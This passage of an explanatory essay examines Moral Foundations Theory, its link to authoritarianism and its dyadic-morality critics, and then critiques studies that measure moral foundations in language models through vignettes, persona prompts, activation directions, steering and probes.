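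Political psychologists were measuring two relevant traits long before MFT. Right-wing authoritarianism is a tendency to submit to established authorities, defend convention and be hostile to people who defy either. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory* (Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi, 2014) found that conservatives' greater authoritarianism statistically explained their higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity, and that liberals' weaker preference for group dominance statistically explained their higher scores on care and fairness.

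An invented example shows what "statistically explained" means. Suppose conservatism correlates at 0.40 with authority scores and at 0.55 with authoritarianism, and authoritarianism correlates at 0.65 with authority scores. Among people who are equally authoritarian, the standardized effect of conservatism on authority scores is then

(0.40 − 0.55 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.06

Almost all of the political difference disappeared. Kugler and colleagues then questioned whether psychologists should treat preferences that stem from authoritarianism as moral. They also found that people with high scores on the binding foundations tended to be more hostile to other groups and more supportive of discrimination.

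The connection between the foundations and political ideology isn't in much doubt. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) linked the binding foundations to authoritarianism and the individualizing foundations to views about equality. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) linked binding scores to a need to reduce uncertainty and threat, and individualizing scores to empathy.

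The interpretation is harder to settle because authoritarianism scales and the MFQ-30 both include questions about obedience and respect for authority, so controlling for one will remove most of the variation in the other. The result would also be the same if a strong authority foundation made people authoritarian. MFT's proponents accept the connection, and Graham and colleagues cited the heritability of authoritarianism in support of their theory. They also acknowledged that the binding foundations can "motivate horrific behavior," and added that reciprocity underlies blood feuds as well as justice.

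Whether an authoritarian's beliefs count as moral depends partly on how "moral" is defined. For measurement, the overlap between binding scores and authoritarianism matters more. If binding scores mostly measure authoritarianism, a language model with low scores is not authoritarian, but it could still be quite conservative.

### Which comes first

In 2009, Graham and colleagues left open whether people adopt a political side and then its moral concerns, or whether the concerns come first. Each might also influence the other, or something else might produce both.

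*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) tested whether moral foundations behave like innate, lasting traits by surveying Australian twins in about 2008 and again in about 2010. The twins' foundation scores changed considerably between the surveys, and these changes explained little of the change in their political attitudes. The study also found little evidence that the foundations were heritable.

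Haidt had reviewed an earlier version of the paper for another journal, and later published his review. His main objection was that the first survey had only two items per foundation. In his own data, those items had an average alpha of 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the 20-item questionnaire that the researchers used in the second survey. Even a perfectly stable trait would then show a correlation of only √(0.53 × 0.71) = 0.61 between the two surveys.

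Random error lowers estimated heritability in the same way. In a simple twin study, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If the true correlations are 0.40 and 0.20, heritability is 0.40. With a measure whose reliability is 0.53, the observed correlations shrink to about 0.21 and 0.11, and the estimate falls to about 0.21.

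Smith and colleagues defended their two-item scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with the four-item versions. But the four-item versions included the same two items, so the scores would correlate even if the items were unrelated. Haidt ran the same comparison on columns of random digits and got a correlation of 0.74.

This is a strong reply, but his figures also suggest that the six-item scale predicts ideology better partly because its questions are more political. In his data, loyalty's correlation with ideology was 0.43 on that scale and 0.18 on the twin study's two items. The shorter scale's lower reliability should have reduced the correlation only to about 0.36. The rest of the drop presumably comes from content, since the two items were both abstract relevance questions. Loyalty was also only weakly linked to politics on such questions in 2009.

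Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, followed up with three data sets from two countries. Studies that question the same people repeatedly, called panel studies, can compare prediction in both directions:

F₂ = aF₁ + bI₁ + error

I₂ = cI₁ + dF₁ + error

Data from two surveys taken at different times can be used to compare how well earlier ideology predicts later foundation scores with how well earlier foundation scores predict later ideology. According to Penn State, ideology was two or three times better at predicting foundation scores than the reverse, and political attitudes were also more stable.

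Measurement error alone can produce this result. Suppose ideology and a foundation correlate at 0.5, neither changes, and neither affects the other. If the ideology measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the foundation measure 0.7, b is 0.14 and d is 0.05. Ideology seems to predict the later foundation score about three times as strongly as the foundation predicts later ideology, because ideology supplies some of the information that the noisier first measurement of the foundation missed.

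Hatemi and colleagues say that they accounted for the earlier measurement objections and found no sign that the instruments explained the result. Their conclusion depends on how fully they did so. They describe their findings as "some evidence" that ideology is the better predictor, and Hatemi told Penn State that prediction "doesn't prove causation." The panel data give good reason to doubt that foundations drive politics, but less reason to believe that politics drives foundations.

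Haidt also argued that a person's foundations can change without changing their politics, because ideology is "socially sticky." Someone who becomes more compassionate after traveling in a poor country doesn't necessarily change parties. That seems right, but if scores can change while politics stays the same, it is harder to infer a respondent's politics from the scores.

### What could make a language model look liberal

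Kirgis called the models he tested liberal mainly because they were lenient about disloyalty and, to a lesser extent, about violations of authority and purity. Even in a person, this would be weak evidence of liberal politics, because with a correlation of 0.28, someone one standard deviation below average on loyalty should be only 0.28 standard deviations to the left of the political average.

Low binding scores aren't unique to liberals, either. When Graham and colleagues asked people what they would do for money, the 1,034 libertarians scored lowest on all five foundations, and their overall profile was closer to that of liberals than of conservatives. A model with low binding scores could therefore resemble a libertarian rather than a liberal.

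A model could be lenient about disloyalty for at least three reasons. It may lean left. Its developer may have trained it to value honesty, as Kirgis suggested. Or it may be reluctant to endorse group loyalty of any kind, perhaps because its training emphasized treating everyone impartially.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rewriting vignettes such as the one about the employee who jokes with competitors. In one version, a union member jokes with management about the union's shrinking strike fund. In another, the employee wears a competitor's logo to the company picnic, so that being loyal doesn't require keeping a secret.

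| Explanation for the leniency | The group is a union | Honesty is not involved |
|---|---|---|
| Political lean | Model becomes stricter | Model stays lenient |
| Honesty training | Model stays lenient | Model becomes stricter |
| Reluctance about all group loyalty | Model stays lenient | Model stays lenient |

The table covers only cases where one explanation is true, but a model could have all three tendencies. Researchers would also need human ratings of the new vignettes, since people may find some of the wrongs milder than others. Researchers could further check the model's politics by asking it directly about taxes, immigration and abortion.

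### Models that imitate liberals and conservatives

In *Moral Mimicry*, Gabriel Simmons (2023) told models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT families to answer as a liberal or a conservative and explain why an act was right or wrong. He then counted the words related to each foundation in their explanations. The models used more words related to care and fairness when answering as liberals, and more related to loyalty, authority and purity when answering as conservatives.

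Word counts have the same weakness here as in the sermons, because a model may mention loyalty to reject it. But the result suggests these models had learned which moral reasons Americans associate with each side. Graham and colleagues had tried to stop people from using such knowledge when answering for themselves, and a language model trained on thousands of articles about liberals and conservatives has far more of it.

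If a model can produce either a liberal or a conservative profile on request, its answers without a political instruction may be only its default way of speaking. Researchers can still compare that default with the model's own imitations of liberals and conservatives. Suppose a model's mean score on the binding foundations is 2.2 by default, 2.0 when it answers as a liberal and 3.8 when it answers as a conservative. Its default is then (2.2 − 2.0) / (3.8 − 2.0), or about 11 percent, of the way from its liberal score to its conservative score.

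This comparison needs no human baseline, and a constant tendency to give high ratings would cancel out because it raises all three scores equally. But the model's default answers are being compared with its own portrayals of a liberal and a conservative. If its conservative is a caricature who rates every authority item a 5, the default answers will look more liberal than they would beside those of real conservatives.

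## Is perceived harm behind every foundation?

Psychologists who defend dyadic morality argue that every moral judgment rests on perceiving an intentional agent who harms a vulnerable victim. On this view, liberals and conservatives may share a single moral rule and disagree only about who gets hurt. Some critics of MFT, such as the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry, want a different list of foundations, but defenders of dyadic morality deny that the foundations are separate sources of moral judgment. If they are right, a language model may score low on purity because it doesn't treat the acts that researchers chose to represent purity as harming anyone, rather than because it lacks something that people have.

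### An agent, an act and a victim

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, illustrate the idea with a made-up verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers don't know what gishing is, yet they conclude the man did something wrong. Schein and Gray think readers are reacting to the structure of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and damages someone vulnerable.

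All of this depends on what the observer perceives. An earthquake that kills a family is not harm in the theory's sense, because nobody intended it. But some Brahmins in India see harm when an eldest son eats chicken after his father's funeral. They believe it condemns his father's soul to suffer, and they judge it a grave wrong. An observer who doesn't share that belief sees no harm.

Perceived harm also comes in degrees. A chief executive who hits a two-year-old in the face is obviously responsible, and the child is obviously vulnerable. A one-year-old who squashes an ant barely counts as an agent, and the ant barely counts as a victim. People disagree most about acts between these extremes, such as prostitution or censorship, where they can argue over whether anyone is a victim.

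Schein and Gray argue that an immoral act breaks a norm, provokes a negative feeling and involves perceived harm. An adult who spits in his own soup before eating it does the first two, but hardly anyone thinks he deserves punishment. They conclude that immoral acts differ from merely disgusting ones in having a victim.

People who already believe that an act is wrong also tend to perceive a victim, which Schein and Gray call dyadic completion. For example, Dr. Kellogg's guide to health quoted the claim that masturbation had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. Perhaps more often, people perceive the harm first and then condemn the act. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* gives the example of smoking, which people long regarded as a personal choice and began to condemn once it was clear that secondhand smoke harms children.

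On this view, the foundations are convenient names for kinds of moral concern, but they don't explain why anyone has those concerns.

### Varshney's formula

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, writes the theory as

W ∝ f(A × P × H)

where W is how wrong the act seems, A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the victim (or "patient") seems, H is how clearly the act seems to cause the damage, and f is a function left open at this stage.

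Varshney calls the multiplication a placeholder. It captures the claim that an act with no vulnerable victim isn't wrong, since a P of zero makes the product zero. This is supposed to explain why nobody minds if you smash a rock. By contrast, with A = 0.9, H = 0.8 and P = 0, an average would still be 0.57. But Varshney did not derive the product from data, and aims only to formalize the theory, leaving the evidence for it to others.

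Suppose two neighbors, Ruth and Tom, use this rule. They hear that a developer has drained a marsh and that a man has burned a Bible in his garden. They agree that both acts were deliberate (A = 0.9) and clearly had an effect (H = 0.8). They disagree only about who is vulnerable.

| Act | Possible victim | Ruth's P | Ruth's W | Tom's P | Tom's W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draining a marsh | Wildlife | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
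| Burning a Bible | God, or believers | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Ruth would judge the burning exactly as Tom does if she shared his view of how easily God or believers can be hurt. But a researcher who saw only the wrongness ratings would probably say that Tom has a strong purity foundation and Ruth a weak one.

Varshney later expands the formula to W = k(A × P × H)^α. The exponent α describes how strongly a community reacts to perceived harm in general, and the weight k depends on the kind of act. Varshney gives breaking a sacred taboo as an example of an act with a large k.

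That seems to reintroduce purity. If α is 1 and k is 1 for the marsh but 8 for the Bible, Ruth rates the two acts equally wrong, at 0.58, although she sees hardly any victim in the fire. A weight that rises when something is sacred works much like a purity foundation. The weight k must be the same for every kind of act if the formula is to express the claim that harm explains everything.

### Harm in "harmless" wrongs

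The best-known argument against a harm-based theory comes from an unpublished experiment that Haidt and two colleagues described in 2000. They told participants about a brother and sister who have secret, loving, consensual sex, and participants condemned it. When the experimenters assured them that nobody had been hurt, the participants ran out of reasons but did not change their minds. Many psychologists concluded that people can condemn an act without perceiving harm, and that when they mention harm they are rationalizing.

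But participants may not have believed the assurances. Royzman, Kim and Leeman repeated the experiment in 2015 and asked participants how believable it was that the sex would have no bad consequences. They mostly rejected the premise, and kept rejecting it in interviews even after the researchers argued for it.

Schein and Gray also cite an earlier study by Haidt and colleagues that asked adults in Philadelphia and rural Brazil about consensual incest between siblings. Of those adults, 64 percent thought the siblings deserved punishment, 45 percent thought the act was wrong everywhere, and 59 percent could name a victim. Schein and Gray say their theory predicts this close alignment between condemning the act and seeing a victim.

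The percentages alone don't show that the people who wanted punishment were the ones who named a victim. If 59 percent of the sample named a victim and 64 percent wanted punishment, then between 23 and 59 percent did both, which leaves between 5 and 41 percent who wanted punishment without naming a victim. For the theory to hold, that figure must be near 5 percent.

Gray, Schein and Ward tested the idea more directly in five experiments in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014). People perceived victims in supposedly harmless wrongs such as masturbation, and did so more when they had to answer quickly. If people invented the harm afterwards to justify their judgments, time pressure should have made them perceive it less. Thinking about such wrongs also brought harm to mind and led people to perceive more suffering.

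Response times suggest the same. In an experiment that Schein and Gray published in 2015, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, 700 for adultery and abuse, 800 for prostitution and lying, and 850 for disrespect and gossip. They answered questions about harm at least as fast as questions about immorality.

These results are evidence against the view that perceived harm is mere rationalization. They are weaker evidence against pluralism, because a moral judgment can itself cause an immediate perception of harm. Dyadic completion is an example, and MFT's proponents say they accept it.

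An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that an act's impurity makes it seem wrong, with a correlation of 0.5, and that its seeming wrong then makes it seem harmful, with a correlation of 0.8. Perceived harm has no effect on perceived wrongness at all. Impurity and harm will then correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A researcher who predicts wrongness from both will get these standardized effects:

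impurity: (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.21

harm: (0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.71

In this example, harm seems to matter more than three times as much as impurity, even though it causes nothing. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to change how much harm people perceive and see whether those people's moral judgments change too.

### Who seems vulnerable

In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026), Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray report that experimentally changing people's assumptions about who is vulnerable changed their moral evaluations.

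They sorted possible victims into four clusters: the environment, "the Othered," the powerful and the divine. They argue that disagreements about these clusters explain many political debates, including those over immigration, policing and religion. Liberals tend to see vulnerability as depending on group membership, with some groups as victims and others as oppressors, while conservatives tend to see it as varying between individuals and spread more evenly across groups.

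This could explain why conservatives view obedience more favorably when the authority is a military officer, while liberals view it more favorably when the authority is an environmentalist. The two groups may see different people as needing protection. Ruth and Tom have the same kind of disagreement.

But the experiment can't refute MFT by itself. The theory has a care foundation, so it also predicts that people will judge an act more harshly if its target seems easier to hurt. The experiment doesn't show that perceived harm is the only thing that affects moral judgment. MFT's proponents have also objected that this approach leaves unexplained why liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. The contrast between groups and individuals partly answers this.

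### Impure, or odd and mild

Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, argued that experiments comparing harm with impurity had used badly matched examples. Psychologists had typically represented harm with murder and abuse, and impurity with things like eating a dead pet. People rated the standard impurity scenarios as weirder and less severe than both the harm scenarios and the impure acts that participants came up with themselves. Weirdness and severity, rather than impurity, explained the differences they examined in how people judged harmful and impure acts.

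Differences in severity alone can make it look as though people judge purity and harm differently. An earlier experiment found that intention matters less for incest than for killing, and psychologists took this as evidence that people judge the two by different processes. But suppose that doing something by accident always halves its wrongness. The wrongness rating for killing then falls from 10 to 5, and the rating for incest falls from 6 to 3. The drop is smaller for incest, even though intention has the same proportional effect on both.

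Graham replied in *Explaining Away Differences in Moral Judgment* (2015), and Gray and Keeney responded that they had disconfirmed MFT "on its own terms." Graham, Haidt and Peter Ditto rejected that claim on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They wrote that Gray and his colleagues had attacked a version of MFT in which each foundation is an isolated module that detects only its own kind of wrong. MFT's claim is only that people are prepared to learn several kinds of concern, so an impure act can also seem harmful.

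This is a fair defense of the theory, but the experiments are still flawed because they compare mild, odd acts with severe, familiar ones, which is a poor test of any theory.

Experiments that vary the amount of wrongdoing provide better evidence for pluralism. Rottman and Young (2019) found that people judge violence and maltreatment much more harshly when the acts are more frequent or greater in magnitude. Their judgments of sacrilege and deviant sexual acts changed relatively little. A later experiment added harmful acts that were also weird. Magnitude affected judgments of both weird and ordinary harms, but not of purity violations, so the weirdness of purity violations doesn't seem to explain the difference.

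A defender of dyadic morality could answer that a soul, unlike a body, may be ruined all at once. That is possible, but researchers would have to check whether the people making these judgments believe it.

Psychologists also disagree about what purity means. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, found about nine meanings of the word in the research literature, from respecting God to not eating gross things. In their view, psychologists have mainly used purity as a category for wrongs that don't obviously harm another person. The purity vignettes that researchers give to language models fit this description, and range from eating off a corpse to marrying a first cousin.

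If purity is a mixture, it is a weak candidate for a foundation, but its parts don't necessarily have perceived harm in common. Disgust at a dirty kitchen, reverence for a shrine and disapproval of casual sex could have three different sources.

### Has "harm" come to mean everything?

The most serious objection is that Gray and his colleagues define "harm" too broadly. In their SPSP post, Haidt, Graham and Ditto distinguish a strong claim, that all morality reduces to perceived harm, from a weak claim, that harm is the most common or accessible moral concern. They say the experiments support only the weak claim, which they accept for Western cultures and perhaps others. To reach the strong claim, Gray and his colleagues count damage to groups, institutions and souls as harm, which makes it hard to think of a wrong that their definition would exclude.

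Research on suicide shows that the answer may depend on how harm is defined. Rottman, Kelemen and Young gave Americans obituaries of people who had died by suicide or homicide. Participants condemned suicide more if they thought it tainted the dead person's soul, while perceived harm did not significantly predict their judgments. Gray disputed this, and the researchers defended their conclusion in *Purity matters more than harm in moral judgments of suicide* (2014). But Schein and Gray include the destruction of immortal souls among their examples of harm, so the belief that suicide taints the soul, which the study treated as evidence for purity, could also be evidence for harm.

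The broad definition still rules some things out, such as the man who spits in his own soup. It also predicts that the Brahmin family would eventually stop objecting to a son eating chicken if they came to believe that his father's soul is safe whatever he eats.

Schein and Gray describe their theory as a statistical relation that may have exceptions, which they expect to be "rare, unstable, and maintained only with effortful reasoning," so a single counterexample can't refute it. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects that the theory is too rigid, because it treats an agent and a victim as necessary and sufficient conditions when people's categories are much more flexible. Schein and Gray's fuzzy template avoids this objection, but a fuzzier template also makes it harder to say what evidence would count against the theory.

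Haidt, Graham and Ditto also criticized the evidence that liberals and conservatives judge alike, which Schein and Gray had summarized in SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*. It came from seven experiments, each with 79 to 111 online participants, that counted moderates as conservatives. With 50 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Real political differences could easily be smaller, especially when moderates are grouped with conservatives, so finding few significant differences is weak evidence that there are none.

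### What brain imaging can add

In a study published in 2023, Hopp and colleagues scanned the brains of 64 people as they judged moral vignettes. Violations of every foundation produced more activity than breaches of convention in brain regions that people use to think about other minds. But the detailed pattern of activity differed between foundations and varied with participants' politics.

Dyadic morality predicts the shared activity in brain regions used for thinking about minds, since it holds that moral judgment is about an agent's intentions and a victim's suffering. MFT predicts the distinguishable patterns, so the results give some support to both theories.

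Neither finding is decisive. Vignettes about bodily fluids differ in subject from vignettes about sports teams, so they should produce different patterns of activity even if people judge both by looking for a victim. Such patterns might also distinguish burglary from assault, but that wouldn't show that each has its own moral foundation. The same doubt applies to the separable directions inside language models that *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* presents as support for pluralism.

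Experiments on judgment itself could separate the theories better.

| Experiment | Dyadic morality predicts | MFT predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Make a target seem more vulnerable | Harsher judgments | Harsher judgments, through care |
| Match care and purity acts on perceived harm, severity and weirdness | Similar judgments | Some differences remain |
| Truly convince people that an impure act hurt nobody | Most stop condemning it | Many go on condemning it |

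The last experiment would be the most informative but also the hardest to run, as the incest studies showed. Current evidence suggests that people perceive harm in far more wrongs than early accounts of MFT implied. Rottman and Young's results are a good reason to doubt that perceived harm is behind every moral judgment.

### What a model's purity score could mean

The vignettes that researchers give to language models differ in how easy it is to find a victim, sometimes within a single foundation.

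| Vignette | Intended foundation | Who might seem harmed |
|---|---|---|
| A woman throws her cat across the room | Care | The cat |
| A girl tells a boy that his older brother is much more attractive | Care | The boy |
| Someone urinates in a public pool | Purity | The other swimmers |
| A morgue worker eats pizza off a dead body | Purity | Perhaps the dead person or the family |
| Someone refuses to stand for a judge | Authority | Perhaps the judge |

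Schein and Gray point out that all 27 of the set's physical and emotional harm vignettes contain an intentional agent and a vulnerable victim. In the vignettes for other foundations, the victim is often debatable. The acts also differ in how severe and how strange they are. Eating off a corpse is far stranger than insulting a boy's looks, and probably strikes most people as worse.

Suppose people give eight purity vignettes an average rating of 2.8 out of 4. Four have an obvious victim, like the pool vignette, and four don't, like the morgue one. A model matches people's ratings on the first four but rates the others a full point lower, at 1.8. Its average is 2.3, so Kirgis's method would give a purity gap of −0.5. A researcher would then report that the model cares less about purity than people do, even though it disagreed with them only about impure acts with no obvious victim.

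Conversely, a model that has learned to flag health risks might rate the pool very harshly because of those risks alone, and so get a high purity score.

This problem is more acute in the MFQ-30, where one purity statement is that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed. Human respondents may agree partly because they don't believe that no one is harmed, just as participants in the incest experiments rejected the assurance that nothing bad would happen. A language model may take the condition literally and disagree. Its purity score would then be lower because it followed the wording more closely.

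The simplest check is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, how much harm each act did and to whom. Varshney suggests collecting similar ratings of intention, vulnerability and causation from language models, but reports none. The models Kirgis tested rated only how wrong each act was, so his data can't show whether a lack of perceived harm explains their lenient ratings of disloyalty.

Wasson and colleagues' results are suggestive but mixed. Most of their models ranked physical harm as the worst kind of wrong and put emotional harm near the bottom. A scale of how obvious the damage is would explain this better than a single care foundation. But the models also ranked purity violations above emotional harm, which doesn't fit such a scale, because a boy who has just been called ugly is a more obvious victim than a corpse.

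Ratings of harm would have the same weakness in models as in people, since a model might call an act harmful only because it had already judged it wrong. Researchers could instead rewrite the vignettes to make the victim obvious. In one, for example, the dead man's widow could walk into the morgue during lunch. If the original gap arose because people saw a victim and the model didn't, it should shrink. If the model gives less weight to purity, people should still rate the act as worse than the model does. Researchers would need new human ratings for each version, and a person who reads both versions will notice what changed. The models' side is easy because a model can judge each version in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the other.

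Researchers could also ask a model how vulnerable immigrants, police officers, coral reefs and God are, and compare its answers with those of liberals and conservatives. That would test its politics without relying on the foundations, but the result might be misleading. A model trained to treat all groups alike might rate them all as equally vulnerable, a pattern that Womick and colleagues associate with conservatives, even if its foundation scores look liberal.

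## Are moral foundations represented inside language models?

Instead of relying on a model's answers, researchers with access to its internals can record the numbers it computes while it processes a description of a cruel or disloyal act, and check whether those numbers differ between foundations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu and colleagues found such differences in 14 models. Their results show that models learn many of the distinctions people make when they write about morality, but don't support the paper's larger conclusion that morality has several dimensions rather than a single dimension of harm.

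### A direction for each foundation

A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. An activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and subtracting one point from another gives a direction.

Yu and colleagues started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, giving them about 200 for each foundation. They did the same for breaches of social convention. They then recorded each vignette's activation at its last token and calculated, for each layer,

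v = (1/n) Σ hᵢ − (1/m) Σ hⱼ

The first term is the average activation on a foundation's n vignettes, and the second is the average on m contrast vignettes, usually the breaches of convention. They rescaled v to a length of 1.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average activation was (5, 1) for care vignettes and (2, 5) for breaches of convention. The difference is (3, −4), which becomes (0.6, −0.8) when rescaled to length 1. A new text with the activation (4, 1) scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on care, and one with the activation (3, 3) scores −0.6.

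Vignettes about breaches of convention are a sensible contrast with the moral ones because both describe someone misbehaving. Yu and colleagues also checked that the sets of vignettes had similar lengths and that the moral ones weren't uniformly more negative in tone.

### Small differences between Reddit posts

They tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, without giving the model the labels. For each foundation, they measured how many standard deviations separated the scores of its posts from those of non-moral posts. Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

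In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, the moral posts scored higher than the non-moral posts, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The AUC, which is the chance that a random post about the foundation outscores a random non-moral post, was above 0.55 in every case, where chance would give 0.5. These differences are real but small. If the scores follow a bell curve, even the largest distance, 0.71, gives an AUC of only about 0.69.

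Yu and colleagues also reported each figure at the layer where the separation was largest, which makes the separation look somewhat stronger than it was overall. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower than the non-moral ones at a third of the layers, averaged over the five foundations.

Further training increased the distance for care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and for purity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but reduced all five distances in Qwen2.5-7B. The base models already separated the posts, and Yu and colleagues seem right to conclude from this that models pick up these distinctions from ordinary text.

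### What the directions consist of

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a separate neural network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Two of the autoencoders in the study each had about 131,000 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognizable.

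Yu and colleagues picked the ten features closest to each foundation's direction at selected layers of four models. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most, and people who knew MFT checked the descriptions. Some features fit their foundation well, such as one for definitions of compassion. Others are merely topics, and a text can be about a government, for example, without implying that anyone should obey it. The care features include one for low-calorie food, and the authority features include one for the founding of institutions, whose sample text is about an Irish plan to plant 600,000 trees.

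### Changing the model's answers

A direction might be readable in a model without affecting what the model does. To test this, Yu and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + αv

They used seven values of α, from −20 to +20 percent of the activation's usual size. If the care direction affects the answers, adding it should raise the care score and subtracting it should lower the score. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose with α in a nearly straight line (R² of at least 0.90).

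This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a combination needed to meet the standard at only one layer to pass. Small changes to a model's activations in any direction tend to have roughly proportional effects. A random direction would probably raise the care score at some layers and lower it at others, so it might pass too. Yu and colleagues used a random baseline when they compared features with foundation directions, but they don't report steering with random directions.

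The effects also look modest. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the reported slope is 1.42, so the largest push raises a score by 1.42 × 0.20 = 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Steering along the autoencoder features had a larger effect in 17 of 20 comparisons. Neither method did much damage to the models' general knowledge.

For each foundation direction, the study reports only the matching MFQ-2 score. If the care direction raised loyalty and purity scores just as much, it would be acting on a general tendency to give high ratings. The MFQ-2 also comes from the same theory as the vignettes, so success on it mainly shows that two sets of MFT materials agree.

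Yu and colleagues did try two outside measures. They steered models toward care and away from authority, then gave them a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values and asked how liberal or conservative they were. The Schwartz scores moved in the predicted direction in 76 percent of 84 cases. One of the six outcomes is the average of two others, so the 84 cases are not all independent.

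The political result was worse. Only four of the 14 models moved toward the liberal end, while six moved toward the conservative end and four hardly moved. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write in the main text that steering recovered the link between the binding foundations and conservatism. In an appendix, they suggest that a single question is noisy and that later training discourages models from stating political views. Either could be true, but the result does not support inferring a model's politics from its foundations.

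### Several foundations or one kind of harm?

The 35 successful comparisons can't distinguish MFT from dyadic morality, because each compares one foundation with non-moral posts. Even if a model had only a single direction for harm, all five kinds of moral post could score higher on it than non-moral posts, and all 35 comparisons would succeed.

Comparisons between foundations are more relevant, and Yu and colleagues report them in an appendix. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27, much as they were in the British questionnaire answers. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups it with care. Purity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models.

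Yu and colleagues attribute the overlap to training that rewards compliance, and warn against treating it as a direct test of MFT as a theory of people. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to the foundations that did separate, so Yu and colleagues can't count that separation as support for pluralism while attributing the overlap to training.

Even a clean separation between care and purity would be compatible with dyadic morality. As with the brain scans, the vignettes were about different subjects, which is enough to produce different activations. Models also distinguish between kinds of harm, but that doesn't make each kind a moral foundation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes linear probes (simple classifiers) that accurately identified subcategories of harmful questions. New probes still succeeded after the researchers removed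 the direction the first ones had used.

To support MFT over dyadic morality, researchers would have to show that the foundation directions explain something that perceived harm doesn't. Yu and colleagues had people rate how wrong a sample of the vignettes was, but report no ratings of harm. They list as a limitation that it remains unclear how their results relate to dyadic morality.

The same method would work for astrology. Researchers could build a direction for each star sign from horoscopes, test it on labeled posts from an astrology forum, and steer a model until it answered a personality quiz the way a Scorpio is supposed to. That would show that the model had learned what people say about Scorpios, but it wouldn't show that people born under that sign are secretive.

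### Other searches for the foundations

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty. The probes were almost perfectly accurate, but so were probes for verb tense and grammaticality, so we can learn little about how models represent morality from accuracy alone.

The angles between the directions are more informative. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts. This suggests the moral directions are distinct but share something, which could be harm, wrongness or just emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he didn't run the control for emotion.

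He also found that the directions depended heavily on the texts used to build them. When he rebuilt them from 30 of the original vignettes, the similarity between the new and old directions for the same foundation ranged from only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty). With five vignettes per foundation, random error must account for some of the mismatch. Still, "the authority direction" reported in a paper may depend largely on the examples that paper used. When an algorithm grouped the activations without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations.

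*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, based on crowd workers' judgments of which foundation an everyday action involved and how good or bad it was. Across 23 models, the best linear probe explained only 26 percent of the variation in these judgments. Each label came from a single annotator, so some of the unexplained variation is probably human disagreement that no probe could predict.

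Li and colleagues also compared each model's average activation for clear examples of care with its average for clear examples of harm. The similarity would be negative if a model represented the two as opposites, but it was positive in 18 of the 23 models. For respecting and subverting authority, it was positive in 21. It was positive in only four models for fairness and cheating, two for loyalty and betrayal, and none for pure and degrading acts. For care and authority, most models therefore seem to represent an action's topic more clearly than whether the action is good or bad.

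### Recognizing a category and judging by it

A model may distinguish moral categories without using them to decide what is wrong. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested this on 14 open models in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, using pairs of phrases that differ by a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking the child. Other pairs involve prudence (inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or evidence.

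They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that most affected a model's moral verdicts. To measure a head's effect, they ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced that head's output with its output from the better phrase, and checked how far the verdict moved. They chose the ten heads in each model that stood out most on moral pairs and tested them on new pairs.

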